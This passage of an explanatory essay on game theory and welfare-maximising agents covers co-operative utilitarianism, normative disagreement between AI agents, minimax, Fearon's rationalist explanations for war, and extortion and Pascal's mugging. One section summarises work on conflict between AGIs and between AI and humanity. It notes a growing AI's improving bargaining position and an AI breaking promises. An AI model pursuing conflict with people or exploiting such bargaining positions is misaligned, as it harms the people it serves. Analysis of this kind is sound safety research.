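Regan discusses another repair, which Peter Singer and others had suggested. Each agent could take an equal share of the credit for whatever the participants achieve together, instead of asking what difference an act makes. Suppose that 60 people can jointly produce a benefit of 50, that 59 are already taking part, and that anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit alone. The sixtieth person's share would be 50/60, which is less than 1, so under this rule he should stay out, even though joining would secure the whole 50. Sharing the credit in effect gives the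 agents separate totals to maximise, so they lose the benefit of a common aim.

### Regan's co-operative utilitarianism

Regan thinks people want two things from a utilitarian theory. Individuals who follow it should do as much good as they can in their circumstances, and if everyone follows it, they should together do as much good as they can. Act utilitarianism meets only the first demand. Regan looks for a theory that meets a stronger requirement, which he calls adaptability. The people who follow an adaptable theory, however many there are, together produce the best results possible given how everyone else behaves. He proves that no theory concerned only with which act to do can be adaptable. An adaptable theory also has to govern how agents reach their decisions.

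His proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, has five steps. First, an agent is ready to join others in producing the best consequences. Second, he works out which others are equally willing, understand the situation and can identify one another. Third, he finds out how everyone else is behaving, or how they would respond to what the co-operators do. Fourth, he identifies the best plan for the co-operators given what he has found. Fifth, he does his part in that plan.

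If Whiff and Poof both follow this procedure successfully, each recognises the other as a co-operator, sees that their best joint plan is to push, and pushes. If Poof isn't a co-operator and won't push, Whiff holds back, because an agent with nobody to co-operate with does what act utilitarianism requires. A co-operative utilitarian who weights both parties equally would therefore still co-operate with the selfish adversary in the example game and end up with nothing. Regan's theory solves a problem for agents who share an aim, but doesn't protect them against someone with a different aim.

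The hard step is recognising the other co-operators. Whiff's judgement of Poof depends on what Poof thinks of Whiff, which depends on what Poof thinks Whiff thinks of him, and so on. If each wrongly decided that the other was not a co-operator, both would hold back and the outcome would be worth only 6. Regan replies with a more detailed procedure, which he argues is not circular and takes a finite number of steps. Agents who complete it successfully always identify one another. They don't need to predict each other's acts, only to know that each will act on the plan he arrives at.

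Success is a demanding condition because it requires correct beliefs about other people's motives and beliefs. Regan also leaves out the effects of deliberating, such as the time it takes, when he claims that the theory produces the best results. The forum discussion *Co-operative Utilitarianism* takes from his work the importance of following a theory, rather than merely behaving as it recommends. Two agents who both hold back from pushing conform to act utilitarianism, but neither has tried to find out whether the other would have pushed too.

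### When the beliefs differ

Suppose two agents share W exactly and have to decide whether to evacuate a town. Evacuation would lower welfare by 10 units. A flood would lower it by 100 if people stayed, and evacuation would prevent that whole loss. Each agent will therefore favour evacuation if it puts the probability of a flood above 10%, and oppose it if it puts the probability below 10%. One agent puts it at 30% and begins to evacuate the town. The other puts it at 5% and blocks the evacuation.

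These agents could fight as hard as two agents with opposite values. The one that expects a flood thinks evacuation will save a net 20 units, so it would give up almost 20 to force the evacuation through. The other thinks evacuation will waste 5 units and would give up almost 5 to stop it. Someone watching could easily conclude that one of them didn't care about the townspeople.

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two agents' estimates must be equal if three conditions hold, which rules out this dispute in those cases. The agents must have the same prior, meaning they would have assigned the same probabilities before either received private evidence. They must both update on their evidence by the rules of probability. Their current estimates must also be common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.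 The agents don't have to reveal their evidence.

In every possibility that the agents' common knowledge leaves open, the first agent's evidence leads it to estimate a 30% chance of a flood. The prior probability of a flood, averaged over all these possibilities, is therefore 30%. The same reasoning applied to the second agent gives 5%. A single prior can't give both figures, so at least one of the conditions must have failed.

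Aumann's theorem would therefore settle the flood dispute if the agents differed only because they had seen different evidence. They could take turns announcing their estimates, each revising its own in response, until the estimates matched. The theorem doesn't help if they started with different priors, for example because one has always trusted the flood model more than the other has. It also doesn't help if either agent doubts the other's honesty or competence. Agents who know they share W have little motive to deceive each other, but an agent that isn't sure may suspect that the other's 5% is an excuse to avoid the expense of evacuating. Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that the agreed estimate is accurate.

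### When the weights or the idea of fairness differ

Two agents can agree on the facts and on everyone's welfare, and still combine the welfare figures differently. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this normative disagreement. They consider artificial agents that different organisations train separately and then deploy to deal with one another, such as two companies' negotiating systems. Their simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend the same concert but don't benefit equally from each one. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

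| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian adds the payoffs and prefers Bach, by 5 to 4, while an egalitarian looks at the worse-off player's payoff and prefers Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. A third rule, named after Nash, multiplies the payoffs. Either concert scores 4 under this rule, but tossing a coin that both players can see scores 4.5, because the expected payoffs are then 3 and 1.5. All three rules are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names makes no difference. But if the first player follows the utilitarian rule and the second follows the egalitarian one, they go to different concerts and both get 0, the worst result under any of these rules.

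A disagreement about weights has the same effect. An agent that adds the payoffs but gives the second player's triple weight prefers Stravinsky, by 8 to 7.

Impartiality does rule out some proposals. If one arrangement gives the players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function ranks the second higher. When the players' positions are symmetric, every impartial function selects a fair coin toss between the two concerts. The problem arises when the positions are asymmetric and more than one outcome is reasonable.

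How often the rules conflict depends on the options. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared the sum with the Nash product in randomly generated choices between three proposals affecting three equal groups. When each group could gain only 1, 51 or 101 units, the rules disagreed in 162 of 19,657 cases, or 0.8%. When the gains could fall anywhere from 1 to 101, they disagreed in about 17%. In one case, about the cost of a medical visit, one proposal saved two groups $101 each and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The unequal proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the higher product. When the rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the higher product as the best compromise. An agent that maximises the sum should therefore expect many people to object to its choice in such cases, even if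 they accept its welfare figures.

Stastny and colleagues tested how normative disagreement affects learning agents trained with two methods, LOLA and amTFT. LOLA accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what its opponent learns. amTFT, a version of tit-for-tat, trains an agent to maximise a chosen welfare function and to punish an opponent that defects. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated concert game, a game of collecting coins on a grid, and an asymmetric version of the coin game. In the asymmetric version, maximising the total payoff benefits one player more than the other, so an agent averse to inequality expects the disadvantaged player to take some extra coins without being punished.

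Agents that had trained separately usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together when both maximised the same welfare function, and much worse when they maximised different ones. The slight drop fits Regan's point that a shared function doesn't ensure co-ordination, though the experiment didn't test his argument. In the asymmetric coin game, amTFT agents sometimes punished an opponent for trying to follow another impartial rule, which they mistook for defection.

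Stastny and colleagues then gave each amTFT agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If an agent detected that its opponent was following a different function, it picked again at random from its own set. It punished only behaviour that a different welfare function couldn't explain. Co-ordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. These were small games in which every agent knew the other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the switching rule by hand. They left disputes about beliefs, like the one over the flood, for future work.

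Flexibility can also leave an agent worse off. An agent willing to follow either the utilitarian rule or an inequality-averse one will follow the inequality-averse rule whenever its opponent accepts nothing else. In the concert game, a second player who insists on Stravinsky gets 2 instead of 1, and the flexible first player gets 2 instead of 4. An opponent that expects flexibility therefore has a reason to accept only the rule that suits it best.

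## How game theory models opposed objectives

The parties in the previous section could disagree about fairness and still agree that some outcomes were better than others. Two players in a zero-sum game can't agree on this, because whatever one gains, the other loses. John von Neumann proved one of game theory's earliest results about these games in 1928.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose an agent can guard only one of two storehouses and a raider can attack only one. The large storehouse holds 3 units of grain and the small one holds 1. The raider takes everything from an unguarded storehouse and nothing from a guarded one, and neither side sees the other's choice in advance.

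If the agent always guards the large storehouse, a raider who knows this takes 1 unit from the small one. If the agent always guards the small one, the raider takes 3. The agent does better by choosing at random, guarding the large storehouse with a probability of three-quarters. An attack there then takes 3 units a quarter of the time, and an attack on the small one takes 1 unit three-quarters of the time. Either way the agent loses 0.75 units on average, even if the raider knows the probabilities. The raider can guarantee himself the same average by also choosing at random, attacking the large storehouse a quarter of the time and the small one otherwise.

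According to von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two guarantees always meet like this in a zero-sum game with two players and finitely many acts, provided the players may randomise. If x and y are the probabilities with which the players choose their acts, and u(x, y) is the first player's expected utility, then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The first player can guarantee an average payoff of at least v, and the second can limit the first player's average payoff to at most v. In the storehouse game, v is −0.75 for the agent.

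To find this guarantee, a player needs to know its own payoffs but not the opponent's plans. But a player who relies on it may gain nothing from an opponent's mistakes. If the raider attacked the large storehouse every time, an agent that noticed could guard it every time and lose nothing, while an agent that kept to its minimax probabilities would still lose 0.75 on average.

### Welfare when one side's gain is the other's loss

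Let u be the utility of the agent's side, and suppose the adversary's utility is −u. If these numbers also measure welfare, the welfare function becomes

W = u + λ(−u) = (1 − λ)u.

When λ is below 1, W is a positive multiple of u, so the agent chooses exactly as a selfish player would, whether λ is 0 or 0.9. When λ is 1, every outcome has the same W, so the agent has no reason to guard one storehouse rather than the other, or to guard either. When λ is above 1, W rises as u falls, so the agent tries to help the adversary, leaving the large storehouse open in the hope that the raider attacks it.

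Calling a game zero-sum does not show that −u measures the adversary's welfare. If two players have exactly opposed preferences over gambles, a theorist can write their utilities as u and −u or as u and −10u. The minimax strategies are the same in both versions, but the welfare total differs because it depends on how much the adversary gains.

Suppose the adversary gains k units of welfare for every unit the agent's side loses. If u is the welfare of the agent's side and λ is the weight the agent gives to the adversary's welfare, the agent maximises W = (1 − λk)u and favours the adversary when λ exceeds 1/k. A patient and a thief who wants to sell her medicine have opposed preferences about who gets it, but the thief's gain in welfare might be a hundredth of her loss. An agent with λ = 1 would then maximise 0.99u and protect the patient. Against a utility monster with k = 10, the same agent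 would maximise −9u and hand over whatever the monster wanted. If the adversary's only gain is malicious satisfaction and the agent follows Harsanyi in excluding it, k is 0 and the agent maximises its own side's welfare whatever λ is.

### Schelling's mixed-motive games

In most conflicts, the two sides share some interests. In a strike, the union and the employer want different wages, but both lose money while the factory is closed. The economist Thomas Schelling called such conflicts "mixed-motive games" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

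The two players in a zero-sum game have nothing to negotiate, and neither has a reason to reveal its plans. In a mixed-motive game, a player may gain by announcing its plans, whether as promises or threats. The example game is mixed-motive because two selfish players both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would most like to be the only one to defect.

A player in a mixed-motive game can still use minimax reasoning to find the highest payoff it can guarantee itself. In the example game, defecting guarantees 2 and cooperating guarantees only 0. But the opponent is no longer trying to minimise the player's payoff, so a player who prepares for the worst may miss a better outcome. If both players reason this way, they get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by both cooperating.

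### Separating cooperation from competition

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) splits any two-player game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. Suppose that in some outcome the first player's payoff is a and the second player's is b. The cooperative part is a common-interest game in which each player gets the average, (a + b)/2. The competitive part is a zero-sum game in which the first player gets (a − b)/2 and the second gets (b − a)/2. Adding the two parts restores the original payoffs.

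Applied to the example game, the split looks like this:

| Agent | Adversary | Payoffs | Cooperative part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 8 | 4, 4 | −4, 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 8, 0 | 4, 4 | 4, −4 |
| Defects | Defects | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The split also shows what λ does. If T is the agent's payoff in the cooperative part and Z is its payoff in the competitive part, the agent's own payoff is T + Z and the adversary's is T − Z. The welfare function is therefore

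W = (1 + λ)T + (1 − λ)Z.

With λ = 1, the agent maximises 2T and ignores the competitive part, which is why it lets a selfish adversary take all 8 units in the example game. With λ = 0, it gives the two parts equal weight, and with λ = −1, it cares only about getting more than the adversary.

Kalai and Kalai use the split to calculate what each player should get when the players can make binding agreements and pay each other. They take the highest payoff in the cooperative part and adjust it by the minimax value of the competitive part. In the example game, the highest cooperative payoff is 5. The competitive part has a value of 0 because defection is dominant for both players, so each player should get 5.

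The adjustment matters when one player is in a stronger position. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so they both go there and make $300 and $100. They would make the most together, $680, if the first went to the beach and made $600 while the second went to the airport and made $80.

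The cooperative part gives each vendor half of $680, or $340. The competitive part has a minimax value of $100 in the first vendor's favour. The first vendor should therefore end up with $440 and the second with $240, so the first pays the second $160 for going to the airport.

If the second vendor maximised total profit, it would go to the airport without being paid, because the move would raise the total from $400 to $680. It would do so even though it would make $80 there instead of $100 at the beach. The payment of $160 would not change the total, so the vendor would have no reason to ask for it. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) give a starker case, in which one player can sacrifice $1 to give the other $3. In their solution, the beneficiary pays $2 for this, leaving each player $1 better off. An agent with λ = 1 would make the sacrifice without payment.

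Nash, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten each proposed solutions to conflicts of this kind. Kalai and Kalai show that these solutions coincide when players can make side payments, and they derive the shared solution from five conditions. Two of these are that the players' total payoff must be as large as possible and that giving a player an extra option must never reduce that player's payoff.

The solution requires binding agreements, though, because an adversary that can keep its 8 units has no need to accept 5. It also covers only two players and assumes that they value money in proportion to its amount. Kalai and Kalai add that even the minimax value is a poor guide to zero-sum games such as chess, which are too complex to solve.

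### Dilemmas in which mutual cooperation is not the best total

Mutual cooperation produces the largest total payoff in the example game, but not in every prisoner's dilemma. In *Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Kuhn and Moresi (1995) call a dilemma utilitarian if mutual cooperation gives the largest total, and nonutilitarian if it doesn't.

Suppose a lone defector in the example game got 12 instead of 8. Selfish players would still face a prisoner's dilemma, but the total would be 10 if both cooperated and 12 if only one did. A welfare-maximiser with λ = 1 would defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. As in Regan's case where only one of two people should push, two such agents could easily make the same choice and miss the best total. Almeida likewise points out that agents who weight everyone equally may have no dominant act when mutual cooperation doesn't give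 the largest total.

Kuhn and Moresi also distinguish pure dilemmas from impure ones. In a pure dilemma, the players can't both improve on mutual cooperation by randomising independently. The dilemma with the payoff of 12 is impure, because if each player independently cooperates four times out of five, each gets 5.2 on average, compared with 5 if both always cooperate.

According to Kuhn's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a symmetric game is pure if the payoff from mutual cooperation is at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. In other words, no other outcome gives the players a larger total.

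When the players' positions differ, a dilemma can be pure without being utilitarian, because only being utilitarian depends on comparing the players' welfare. An asymmetric dilemma is pure if the product of the players' gains from defecting against a cooperator is no greater than the product of their losses from being defected against. In the example game, these products are 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 5 = 25, so the dilemma is pure. Multiplying the adversary's payoffs by ten, as in the utility monster example, changes the products to 90 and 250, so it stays pure. But the players' total payoff is now largest when the adversary exploits the agent, so the dilemma is no longer utilitarian.

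The distinction also affects what a legal penalty would do. Hamish Stewart (1997), in *The Law of Damages and the Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that the ordinary law of damages already serves the purpose that Kuhn and Moresi assign to penalties for defection. Suppose a lone defector must pay the cooperator enough to bring the cooperator up to 5. With the original payoffs, the defector keeps 3 of its 8 units, so it does better by cooperating. If a lone defector gets 12 instead, it keeps 7 after paying damages and still defects, while the cooperator gets 5. The rule therefore prevents defection in the first game and permits it in the second, maximising total welfare in both.

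### Conflicts in which total welfare gives poor guidance

Total welfare leaves some questions open, such as the $160 payment between the vendors. In *Utilitarianism and the Conflict of Interests* (1985), the economist J. Moreh argues that utilitarianism is most relevant to helping, where the agent can take other people's behaviour as given. Moreh adds that in strategic conflicts the utilitarian aim can clash with ordinary moral judgements, and where it doesn't, it may leave questions of fairness unanswered.

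Moreh's main cases are exchange and externalities, which are effects on people who didn't choose the activity that causes them. Suppose a workshop gains 100 units of welfare from running noisy machines, and a neighbour loses 60. The machines raise the total by 40, so an agent that weights both parties' welfare equally would let them run. It would have reason to make the workshop compensate the neighbour only if compensation itself raised the total. He objects that maximising the total is unfair to people who suffer heavy externalities while imposing light ones or none, and to people who get relatively little enjoyment from goods.

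A utilitarian can reply that fairness affects welfare too, since people resent uncompensated harm and may stop cooperating. But this works only when the resentment is large enough to change total welfare, so a neighbour who bears the noise patiently gets less protection than one who complains.

The philosopher Isaac Levi questions whether utilitarianism settles conflicts of value. In *Utilitarianism and Conflict*, a chapter of his 1986 book *Hard Choices*, he notes that utilitarians agree on showing equal concern for everyone in some group but often disagree about who belongs to it. In the example game, a utilitarian who includes the adversary cooperates and one who excludes it defects, yet both can claim to have treated every member of their group equally.

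Levi argued in the previous chapter that a principle of maximising average benefit can be made sensitive to fair distribution, but only where some conflict of values remains unresolved. So utilitarians who boast that their principle resolves every conflict can't use this defence against the charge of unfairness.

### Fearon on why rational parties fight

Even selfish parties have a reason to avoid fighting, because it destroys things they value. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why they don't agree to the result they expect from a war instead of fighting it.

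He illustrates the puzzle with two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each party on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would cost A a share c_A of the prize and B a share c_B. Both would then prefer any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B to a fight. This assumes that neither party likes gambling for its own sake.

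Concern for the other party widens the range of splits A will accept. Suppose A is a welfare-maximiser, each dollar represents one unit of welfare, and λ is the weight A gives to B's welfare. A accepts x dollars if x + λ(100 − x) is at least 30 + 30λ. With λ = 0.2, it would settle for $20 instead of $30, and with λ at 3/7 or more it would let B keep everything. This makes a welfare-maximiser less likely to fight, but an adversary that knows λ knows how little it needs to offer.

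One of the two explanations Fearon finds convincing for war between rational parties is that each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. For example, two parties could fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each. If both are certain of winning, each expects to make $80 from fighting, so no split can satisfy them both. If each puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each demands $50, and a deal is just possible.

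Disagreement alone doesn't explain the fight, because the parties could compare their evidence. Fearon argues that a party may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or willingness to fight, so the other has reason to doubt what it says. Concealment can also be useful. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish on the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Nish writes that many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and he suggests that Japan's policy of secrecy may have been partly responsible.

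The other explanation is that a party may be unable to commit to a bargain. Suppose A and B share a prize of $100 a year for three years. A fight costs each $20 and gives the winner all the remaining prizes. Their chances are equal this year, but from next year B will win 90% of the time. Fighting now is worth $130 to A (half of $300, minus $20). If A waits, fighting next year will be worth nothing (a tenth of $200, minus $20), so B will have no reason to offer A anything. Even if B gives A the whole $100 this year, A does better by attacking now. Both would prefer to share equally for all three years, which would give each $150, but B can't commit to keep sharing once it is stronger.

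A third explanation is that the parties can't divide what they want. Fearon mentions the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which preceded the Franco-Prussian War. He accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because parties can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Mafia leaders have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so a dispute over an indivisible prize can become a commitment problem.

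### Applying these explanations to artificial agents

Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies Fearon's explanations for war to artificial general intelligences, AI systems with a broad range of human-level abilities. Such systems might be much better than states at avoiding war. They could reveal private information by letting an opponent inspect copies of them, or make a treaty binding by jointly building a successor designed to carry it out.

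Clifton gives several reasons why transparency might not be enough to prevent conflict. AI systems may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can make themselves transparent. Developing a transparent successor may take time that a system can't spare while its rivals are gaining power. Some systems may also be too complex for anyone to verify what they have disclosed.

The ability to commit can itself cause conflict. If each side binds itself to accept no less than $60 of the $100, expecting the other to give way, they will fight even though both commitments are credible. Clifton suggests that agents could make conditional commitments, with a further procedure for when those commitments clash. He gives the flexible agents that Stastny and colleagues tested as another example.

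He also considers agents that lose less from conflict because they value harm to their opponents. Training could produce this preference if it rewards agents for scoring higher than their opponents rather than for scoring well. Such training selects for only the competitive part of the split above, which corresponds to λ = −1. An agent trained this way would give up 1 unit to make its opponent lose 2.

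*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same bargaining model to conflict between AI systems and people, and concludes that failures of information and commitment are especially likely there. AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. A growing AI's bargaining position would also keep improving, like party B's in the three-year example.

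Both works are based on a model of war between states, so they identify ways conflict could start but don't show how often it would. Clifton's most hopeful proposal is harder to apply to people, who can't offer copies of themselves for inspection.

### The cost of mistaking a partner for an enemy

An agent may not know whether it is facing a partner or an enemy. Suppose that in the example game a partner would match whatever the agent does, while an enemy would always defect. If the agent has λ = 0.2, mutual cooperation gives W = 6, mutual defection gives 2.4, and cooperating with an enemy gives 1.6. Mistaking a partner for an enemy therefore lowers W by 3.6, while mistaking an enemy for a partner lowers it by only 0.8. The agent should cooperate if it thinks the chance of facing a partner is above about 18%.

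An agent with λ = 1 ranks its own exploitation above mutual defection, so trusting an enemy is not a mistake by its own values. The people it was supposed to protect might rank those outcomes differently.

An agent has more reason to be cautious when an enemy can do more damage. In the storehouse game, an agent that believes a raider's promise to attack the small storehouse may lose 3 units from the large one, while its minimax strategy would lose 0.75 on average. If a lone cooperator in the example game loses 50 units instead of getting 0, the agent with λ = 0.2 should cooperate only when it is at least 93% sure that it is facing a partner. The agent with λ = 1 also has a reason to be careful, because trusting an enemy would now bring the total down to −42.

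## How an opponent can exploit or threaten a welfare-maximising agent

In the example game, a welfare-maximiser with λ = 1 cooperates and lets a selfish adversary take all 8 units. This choice is correct by the agent's own standard, because defecting would have cut the total to 4, though most people would call the result exploitation. Mutual cooperation would have produced a total of 10, but that depended on the adversary cooperating too.

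However, the adversary has learned that it benefits from defecting. That lesson does no harm unless the two meet again, in which case it matters a great deal.

### Repeated exploitation

Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, so the two parties can expect to play ten rounds. If the agent always cooperates, a selfish adversary will always defect. Their expected combined payoff is then 80, all of which goes to the adversary. If both always cooperated, each would expect 50.

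The agent could instead answer any defection by defecting for the next two rounds and then cooperating again. An adversary that believes the agent will do this cooperates, because it expects 50 from cooperating throughout but only about 48 from defecting once and being punished.

Punishment lowers the total from 8 to 4 in each of the two rounds, but the agent should still punish if doing so restores cooperation. The expected total from the start of the punishment is then about 89, compared with 80 if the agent lets the adversary exploit it from then on.

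An adversary can exploit this calculation by continuing to defect when punished. If the agent concludes that punishment will never work, it goes back to cooperating unconditionally, because each further round of punishment would waste 4 units. If the agent gives in after two rounds of punishment, an adversary that defects throughout expects about 70, compared with 50 from cooperating.

Punishment also fails if both parties know which round will be the last. In that round, the agent has no future cooperation to protect, so it cooperates whatever has happened before, and the adversary defects. Nothing the agent does in the second-to-last round can change this, so it has no reason to punish then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

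### Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a similar problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. A Samaritan decides whether to help someone, and the recipient decides how hard to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* sets out Buchanan's payoffs, where 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is the worst.

| Samaritan | Recipient | Samaritan's payoff | Recipient's payoff |
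|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Works more | 4 | 3 |
| Helps | Works less | 3 | 4 |
| Doesn't help | Works more | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't help | Works less | 1 | 1 |

Helping is strictly dominant for the Samaritan, just as cooperating is for the welfare-maximiser. The recipient chooses to work less when he is helped than when he is not.

Sescon shows that the result is the same whoever moves first. If the Samaritan goes first, she knows that the recipient will respond to help by working less, but helping still gives her a payoff of 3, compared with 2 if she refuses. If the recipient goes first, he can safely work less, because the Samaritan must then choose between 3 for helping and 1 for refusing.

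The Samaritan would get a payoff of 4 if she could commit to helping only a recipient who works more. He would then get 3 by working more and 1 by working less. But once he has worked less, refusing to help would give the Samaritan her worst outcome, so he has no reason to believe she will refuse.

These payoffs only rank the outcomes, so adding them doesn't show whether the recipient's choice lowers total welfare. If his extra leisure is worth more than the work he would have done, a welfare-maximiser has no reason to object.

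Buchanan's remedies were to set rules in advance and to delegate the decision to someone instructed to follow them. *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025) reports that he also recommended an ethic of individual responsibility and institutions that avoid personal involvement in welfare programmes. The Foundation for Economic Education recounts one of his examples, in which a teacher raises the grade of a student who complains. Raising the grade is easy at the time, but it encourages more students to complain.

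Buchanan thought that Samaritans needed "strategic courage", the willingness to accept a loss now to avoid exploitation later. A formal analysis, *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show it. The example game suggests why, since answering a defection with defection raises a selfish agent's payoff by 2 but lowers a welfare-maximiser's W by 4 when λ = 1.

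Sescon argues that the Samaritan's dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. He imagines a farming family that works four hours a day and still can't grow enough to eat. If the family receives just enough food to cover the shortfall, it keeps working four hours, but if it receives more, it may cut back to two. If it has unused land and receives a small tractor and training, it may work eight hours. In data on Philippine households, Sescon finds that gifts and remittances were generally associated with less work, but with more work among the people who worked the most. A Samaritan who can choose what kind of help to give may therefore avoid the dilemma without refusing anyone.

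### When the agent should pay a threatener

A recipient in Buchanan's game gets more help by doing less for himself. A threatener goes further by creating a danger that the agent then makes concessions to avoid.

Suppose an adversary threatens to cause a loss of 50 units of welfare unless the agent hands over some resources. The resources are worth 10 to the agent and 6 to the adversary, so with λ = 1, handing them over lowers W by 4. If p is the probability that the adversary will otherwise carry out the threat, and complying is certain to prevent it, the agent should comply when 50p exceeds 4, that is, when p is above 8%.

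With λ = 0, paying would cost 10 and the threshold would be 20%. Counting the adversary's gain as welfare therefore makes the agent easier to extort. It also gives the adversary a reason to exaggerate how much the payment is worth to it.

The threshold probability is the loss from giving in divided by the threatened loss, so an adversary can make up for a lack of credibility by threatening something worse. If the threatened loss were 4 trillion units, the agent would give in at a probability of one in a trillion. This is known as Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that values only paperclips. A stranger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to destroy every paperclip in it unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources.

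Some opponents of giving in argue that anyone wicked enough to make such threats can't be relied on to keep a bargain. Such unreliability can change the answer. If the adversary would carry out half of its threats even after being paid, the threshold in the first example doubles to 16%. But the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, calls the general argument a "cop-out", because it is sometimes reasonable to bet that giving in will work.

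A better argument for refusing is that it may deter threats. Suppose that every adversary threatens an agent that pays, but only one in twenty threatens an agent that refuses, and that one always carries out its threat. An agent that pays then loses 4 per adversary, while an agent that refuses loses 2.5 on average. Refusing is the better policy if fewer than 8% of adversaries would both threaten an agent they knew would refuse and carry out the threat.

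The agent is vulnerable to threats because it calculates the value of each act only when it has to choose. When it meets the one adversary in twenty that makes a serious threat, giving in loses 4 units of welfare and refusing loses 50, so it gives in. The other nineteen can foresee this, so they make threats too.

### Why nobody believes the agent's own threats

The agent could try to deter adversaries by threatening to retaliate. Suppose an attack would lower W by 50, and if the agent retaliated, it would lose 5 and the adversary would lose 30. Once the attack has happened, retaliation can't undo it and would lower W by another 35 if λ = 1. The agent should then retaliate only if doing so would prevent future losses in W of more than 35.

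An adversary that knows the agent's utility function can work out before attacking that the agent won't retaliate. Selfish agents face the same problem, since retaliating would reduce their own utility by 5. But a welfare-maximiser also counts the harm to the adversary as a loss, so the adversary has less reason to fear retaliation the more the agent cares about its welfare.

Promises can fail in the same way. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that offers to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI has nothing to gain from rewarding her, and if she foresees this, she has no reason to treat it well. A welfare-maximiser's promises are somewhat more credible because it values the benefit to Alice. But it will still break its promise if the reward would do more good elsewhere.

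### Williams on other people's projects

Williams has a deeper objection to agents that respond in this way. In *Utilitarianism* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he complains that a utilitarian's decisions depend on other people's projects, meaning the aims and commitments they pursue.

In one of Bernard Williams's examples, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. In the other, George is an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. He is offered a job researching them, and if he turns it down, it will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously.

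Under utilitarianism, Jim should shoot and George should take the job. Williams thinks the first answer is probably right and the second wrong, but he objects to the reasoning behind both. It relies on what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On this view, Pedro's killing of twenty people is simply the outcome of Jim's refusal. Williams replies that Jim's refusal doesn't make Pedro shoot, because Pedro has his own intentions. He adds that a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying.

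A welfare-maximising agent's own projects count for no more than anyone else's. George may have built his life around opposing such weapons, but he has to abandon that opposition if other people have arranged matters so that taking the job would produce more total welfare. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it separates his actions from his convictions.

This is also a practical weakness in a conflict. An adversary can get a welfare-maximiser to do something by making the alternatives worse, as the captain does, without having to convince it that the act is good.

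A utilitarian might answer that the calculation omits side effects. If Jim shoots, he may be tormented by guilt, and other people may follow his example where killing does more harm than good. Williams thinks neither effect matters much here. If shooting is the right act, then Jim's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, and in any case one man's unhappiness counts for little against nineteen lives. Jim's example would do harm only if other people mistook their own situation for his, which is too unusual for many to make that mistake. Williams also notices that utilitarians accept far weaker evidence for side effects when those effects support the conventional answer.

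Williams's argument about precedent doesn't apply to threats, however, because the worry there is that adversaries will learn how the agent responds, and they can do that without being confused. An extortionist who sees the agent give in has correctly learned that threats work. The utilitarian answer is therefore stronger for threats than for Jim's case, although the agent's acts still depend on other people's projects, including those of adversaries it hasn't met yet.

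### Reputation and rules

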